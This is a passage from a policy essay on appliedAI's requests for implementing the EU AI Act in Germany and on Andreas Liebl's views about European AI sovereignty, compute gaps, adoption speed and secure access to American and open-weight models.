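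appliedAI also wanted support programmes to reduce the cost of compliance, strengthen European AI companies and train both developers and the authorities supervising them. Some of this has happened, and appliedAI has been among the beneficiaries. The Bavarian digital ministry funds a programme called the KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger, which offers small companies, start-ups and public bodies training and tools for complying with the Act. The appliedAI Institute leads it, in cooperation with three universities.

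Lastly, appliedAI favoured an innovation council, with members from industry, AI initiatives, start-up centres and start-ups, as a counterweight to the AI Office. appliedAI is an AI initiative and its co-owner, UnternehmerTUM, is a start-up centre, so both would have been natural candidates for seats. The closest existing body is the Act's Advisory Forum, which held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It elected one co-chair from a Portuguese AI company and another from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation. The forum therefore balances different interests within one body, whereas appliedAI wanted a body to speak for innovation.

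### appliedAI's requests for Germany's implementing law

By March 2026 the Institute was worried about a patchwork of AI supervision inside Germany. The Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, and the German government had drafted a law to appoint them. Lajla Fetic, the Institute's head of public interest and policy, assessed the draft for a Bundestag hearing on 23 March, and she credits Liebl and five others with ideas for her assessment. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Fetic, 2026), she expected at least a hundred German authorities to have some part in supervising AI, whereas Spain and Poland had each named one central authority.

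She would have preferred one or a few authorities, but accepted that this might require a treaty between the federal government and the states. Failing that, she wanted the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates networks such as telecommunications, to have the staff and the mandate to ensure that all the authorities interpreted the Act the same way. Authorities that disagreed about a case would have to follow a formal procedure to reach a common decision.

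Some of her other proposals are more modest versions of the requests of January 2024. She asked for shared guidelines, a central contact for companies and published measures of how long advice takes, where the earlier requests had called for binding answers within three months. Small companies would get a simpler route to compliance, with templates, checklists and standard forms of proof. She wanted regulatory sandboxes where developers could test their systems, in real or simulated conditions, as well as get legal advice. She also asked for a first review of the agency's advice after 12 months instead of three years.

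## Can Europe be sovereign in AI against the United States and China?

The AI Act gave European companies common rules but did not provide models or computing power. Whether Europe can be sovereign in AI depends first on what "sovereign" means. It may mean that Europeans build leading models themselves, that Europe has secure access to models from elsewhere, or that its companies and authorities apply AI well.

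German expert bodies emphasise the first two meanings. EFI's *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), a chapter of the annual report by the German government's expert commission on research and innovation, defines an economy as sovereign in a technology if it can maintain and develop the technology and help set its standards. An economy is also sovereign if it can obtain and use the technology without depending one-sidedly on others. The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a German commission on competition and AI, describes sovereignty as self-determined action and the ability to build one's own infrastructure, rather than as isolation. Skilful use is not enough under either definition, because a manufacturer that uses an American model better than anyone else could still lose it if the US government ordered the supplier to withdraw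 it.

### What Liebl means by sovereignty

Liebl left little on record about the United States and China in 2023 and early 2024. He moderated a 2023 panel on generative AI in Europe, listed in DLD's *Andreas Liebl*, and talked about language models on *The legeslative lasagne*, but the published descriptions do not quote him on either country. In appliedAI's statement of January 2024, his colleague Frauke Goll, rather than Liebl, spoke of digital sovereignty.

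His detailed comparison comes from a 2026 interview with the technology news site The Recursive, so it is not evidence of what he thought while the Act was being negotiated. He uses all three meanings of sovereignty and puts them in a definite order. He rules out European leadership in models for the next three years. Meanwhile, he wants Europe to secure access to other countries' models, "until we genuinely have competing ones", and to apply them as fast as possible. The emphasis on application is much older, since UnternehmerTUM (2018) already presented appliedAI as an initiative for applied AI.

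### Is Europe a hundred times too small?

Liebl says that Europe lacks the compute, the electricity and the model providers to keep up, and that its efforts are "a factor of a hundred to a thousand smaller" than those in China and the United States. His source is the Observatory, appliedAI's own projection of AI trends. Even tenfold productivity would not close such a gap:

- With a hundredth of the resources, Europe would achieve 10 × 1/100 = 1/10 as much.
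- With a thousandth, it would achieve 10 × 1/1,000 = 1/100 as much.

Liebl says Europe would still be 10 to 100 times behind, but he does not say what he is measuring, and most of the available figures show a smaller gap. The table combines EFI's data with iwd's *Die KI-Baustellen der EU* (2026), a set of charts from the German Economic Institute.

| Measure | EU or Europe | United States | China | US figure divided by European | Source |
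|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related spending on research, data and equipment, 2023 | €130bn | €310bn | – | 2.4 | EFI |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $19bn | $109bn | $9bn | 5.7 | iwd |
| Venture capital invested in AI, by investor's home region, 2025 | $13.1bn | $119.8bn | $16.3bn | 9.1 | EFI |
| Significant new AI models, 2025 | 1 | 43 | – | 43 | iwd |

His claim about capital looks wrong for China. European private investment in AI was about twice the Chinese figure in 2024, and European venture capital was only slightly below China's in 2025. These figures may miss much of what the Chinese state and large Chinese companies spend, but they give no sign of a hundredfold gap.

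The figures on computing power fit his claim better. EFI counts about 26,000 H100 equivalents in Germany's large documented data centres in 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia processor used as a unit of AI computing power). It puts American capacity at about six times China's and describes European countries as orders of magnitude behind. The underlying data cover only 10–20% of the world's large data centres, so the comparison is rough. When data centres of every kind are included, Europe had a third of American capacity in 2024, according to iwd. Europe has many ordinary data centres but very few of the large ones that companies use for AI.

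The factor of a hundred also fits some individual projects. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2025), committed to raise and spend €3 billion on three European frontier laboratories, or about €1 billion each. Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, roughly a hundred times as much as each laboratory would receive, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), although Meta's figure covers its entire business. Meta's models still do not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so money does not guarantee a leading model.

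Liebl estimates that the large European providers are about one year behind in general intelligence. This lag is surprisingly small if they have a hundredth of their competitors' resources. He does not explain it, but developers probably need fewer resources to match a level others have already reached, because they can copy published methods and learn from open models.

His point about electricity applies more to Germany than to Europe as a whole. Connecting a German data centre to the grid can take up to seven years, so a project that starts now could miss Liebl's three-year window. Power can also make up about half of a data centre's operating costs. EFI notes that France and the Nordic countries have cheaper power and spare grid capacity.

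The EU's main plan for expanding compute was to build five "gigafactories", AI data centres with about 100,000 H100 equivalents each. Together they would have almost 20 times the capacity that EFI counted in Germany. But public money would cover at most 35% of the initial investment and none of the running costs, and processors need replacing after three to five years. By June 2026 the EU had scaled the plan down, according to AI Frontiers. EFI points out that the companies filling the largest American data centres, such as OpenAI and Google, have no European counterpart, so many users of a gigafactory would have little experience with AI.

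### Handicaps that Liebl does not list

Liebl adds growth capital to his list and calls it Europe's "major disadvantage" compared with the United States. He does not mention regulation. When The Recursive asked what had changed for organisations deploying AI in Europe, he talked about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the pace of new technology. This suggests that the AI Act was not uppermost in his mind, though the interviewer did not ask about it directly and he may still consider it harmful.

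EFI does count regulation among Europe's obstacles, but one of its most concrete examples concerns data protection law, not the AI Act. Legal doubts delayed foundation models from German research by several months, and the researchers then released them under a licence that excluded commercial use. EFI also reports that many experts consider the lack of data a bigger obstacle than the lack of compute. Data is also missing from Liebl's list.

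### Four lines of AI progress

Liebl divides AI progress into four lines and thinks Europe can still do something in at least two of them.

Liebl sees no chance for Europe in **model capability**. He thinks the scaling laws still hold, meaning that models keep improving with more computing power and data, so the countries with the most resources will lead. Researchers such as Yann LeCun might find a more efficient architecture, but he would expect the United States to lead there too. He says Europe has to "take whatever is there", and he considers it lucky that enough open-source models keep up.

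Liebl's main hope is **agentic orchestration**, which means dividing a complex job among many AI agents. He compares a lone genius developing a car with a company where average people succeed at it together because their processes and roles are well organised. Likewise, a European firm could buy the same models as everyone else and get better results, because it knows how to divide up the work in its own field.

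He supports this with a short history of appliedAI's customers. In 2017, a start-up selling quality control software could tell a factory how much it would reduce the defect rate. Generative AI removed most of this advantage because everyone was using the same services from Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. With agents, knowledge of a particular industry matters again. Agents might also ease the shortage of growth capital, because a start-up could grow with fewer employees.

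This is plausible, but Liebl also says the big platforms quickly made start-ups' products obsolete during the generative AI years, and they could try to do so again by selling orchestration along with their models. European firms would then have an advantage only where they had industry knowledge that the platforms lacked.

Liebl doubts that Europe will take part in **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He names Anthropic and Japan's Sakana among the companies working on it. If they succeed, Europe's one-year lag could grow, and access to foreign models would become more valuable. He sees Chinese companies as the main innovators in **robotics**, with some room for Europe in components and infrastructure.

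### Can Europe compete by applying AI faster?

Liebl calls closing the adoption gap "a legitimate European strategy". He argues that AI improves exponentially while ordinary companies adopt it more linearly, so the gap between what is possible and what companies do keeps growing, in Europe and elsewhere. A region that kept this gap small could gain an advantage without building the best models.

Europe's starting position is better in AI adoption than in compute. Büchel (2026), in *AI Competitiveness*, found that the share of companies using AI in Europe was comparable to that in the United States and China. Estimates of this share vary widely by source, however. iwd puts the European share at about 80%, while the Eurostat survey cited by EFI, which covers companies with at least ten employees, found 26% in Germany and 42% in Denmark in 2025. The German share had risen from 11.6% in 2023.

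Such figures are of little use in assessing Liebl's argument, because a company counts as a user whether its staff occasionally consult a chatbot or AI agents run its supply chain. iwd also found that European companies take on average more than twice as long as their global competitors to turn foreign AI technology into innovations of their own. This supports his diagnosis that Europe is too slow, but it also means that Europe is currently behind in the field where he would prefer it to compete.

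Liebl wants Europe to concentrate on companies that want to lead. He says he asked the European Commission whether it wanted everyone to move at the speed of the slowest or to select the leaders and let them pull the others along, and he favours the second. Many established German companies, he says, are defending a leading position and see more to lose than to gain, and unions there are deeply sceptical of change. These companies could buy start-ups or hire their people, including those from start-ups that failed. He wants the ambitious companies to get the equivalent of an Olympic training programme, with a defined target and systematic support until they reach it.

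Liebl does not say who would pick these companies or by what criteria. In 2025, 55% of large companies in the EU used AI, but only 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees did. A programme for the fastest companies could therefore easily end up helping those that need it least, although Liebl does want to help the others follow. appliedAI has an interest in this strategy, since it sells training and AI projects to large companies and is now building agent-based workflows for start-ups.

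### How secure is access to American models?

Events have tested secure access more severely than any other part of Liebl's strategy. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer that day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall.

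The Next Web (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among those that lost access without notice, and that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

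The economic damage was probably small. AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable, remained available, and that open-source models were only months behind. Most European companies did not need the best model. Cyber defence was an exception, because defenders need strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The order showed that Washington could withdraw a model from its allies within hours, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would do so to pressure them. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers the fear overblown. He thinks the government reacted hastily to a security report with the only tool it had, and that it could coerce allies in ways that would hurt its own companies less. But he also reports that the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked Washington for guaranteed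 access to chips and models and got nothing.

Liebl does not say how Europe should obtain such a guarantee. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). AI Frontiers suggests using data centres as leverage, because American developers are short of computing power. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. If Liebl is right about compute and electricity, however, Europe will have little of this leverage before 2029. It already has some leverage in chip manufacturing, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on German optics and lasers.

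### Do open-weight models solve the problem?

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. No government can switch off a copy that a company already has. If open models stay only months behind the best closed ones, an export ban would leave European firms with somewhat weaker models rather than none. Liebl's strategy depends on this more than his brief remark about open-source models suggests.

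The strongest objection to a strategy of applying other countries' models comes from the economist Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. She was attacking the idea that America should build the models and Europe supply the factories, not Liebl's interview, but much of her argument applies to both:

1. A model that runs deep inside a manufacturer takes in its processes, trade secrets, prices and customer contracts.
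2. The more closely the company ties its work to one supplier, the harder it becomes to switch.
3. Profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives.
4. Contracts cannot protect the manufacturer for long, because circumstances change and long-term promises are hard to enforce.

The supplier therefore gets most of the profit. Caffarra cites Europe's experience with app stores and search engines, where European businesses also hoped for fair terms.

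European companies can do the most about her second step. A firm that builds its own orchestration, keeps its data separate and can switch models still has an alternative. Caffarra cites open-weight models as a reason not to accept any price for American ones. But a firm that hands the whole process to one American supplier because this is quickest would follow Liebl's advice about speed and end up in the position Caffarra describes.

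Open weights also leave other dependencies in place. Companies still need processors, and Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for the main type. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Reiners notes that their appeal is growing just as the EU has begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology seriously. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing its newest models, European users would keep the old ones but gradually fall behind.

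### The case for building European models

There were calls for European models before the cut-off. Fraunhofer (2023) reported that 73% of major AI models came from the United States, 15% from China and less than 2% from Europe, and argued that training on European languages was immensely important. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, 33 models had crossed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by June 2025, and two of them were European, both from Mistral.

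After June 2026 the argument shifted to security. Bienert (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is being decided now*, called for open European models on European infrastructure. T-Systems, the Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that published his article, has a commercial interest in such infrastructure. To be useful, a European model would have to be good enough for a company to switch to, but not the best in the world. Having such a model would also strengthen Europe's bargaining position over American models. For many tasks this may be a modest requirement, since IE.F (2024) found that smaller models tailored to a particular use often bring more value in practice than the largest ones.

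Europe's projects so far are also modest. Publicly funded models such as Teuken-7B and EuroLLM-9B have 7 and 9 billion parameters, while EFI puts leading commercial models at more than 500 billion. Mistral Large 3, with up to 675 billion, is an exception. Germany has set aside €1 billion for a joint project of 13 EU countries to develop foundation models and specialised models for industry.

Liebl's objection is mostly about time. He says that even if Europe gave a new OpenAI a hundred billion tomorrow, the company would need one to two years or longer to start growing and get access to the compute. SPRIND's €3 billion, split among three laboratories, is a small fraction of that sum. EFI recommends accepting dependence for now where Europe cannot avoid it, while working systematically to reduce it. Liebl's position is compatible with this, because his forecast covers only three years and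 he expects to need foreign models only until Europe has competitive ones. But he does not say who should build those models or when they should start. By his own estimate, waiting three years to begin would leave Europe dependent well into the 2030s.
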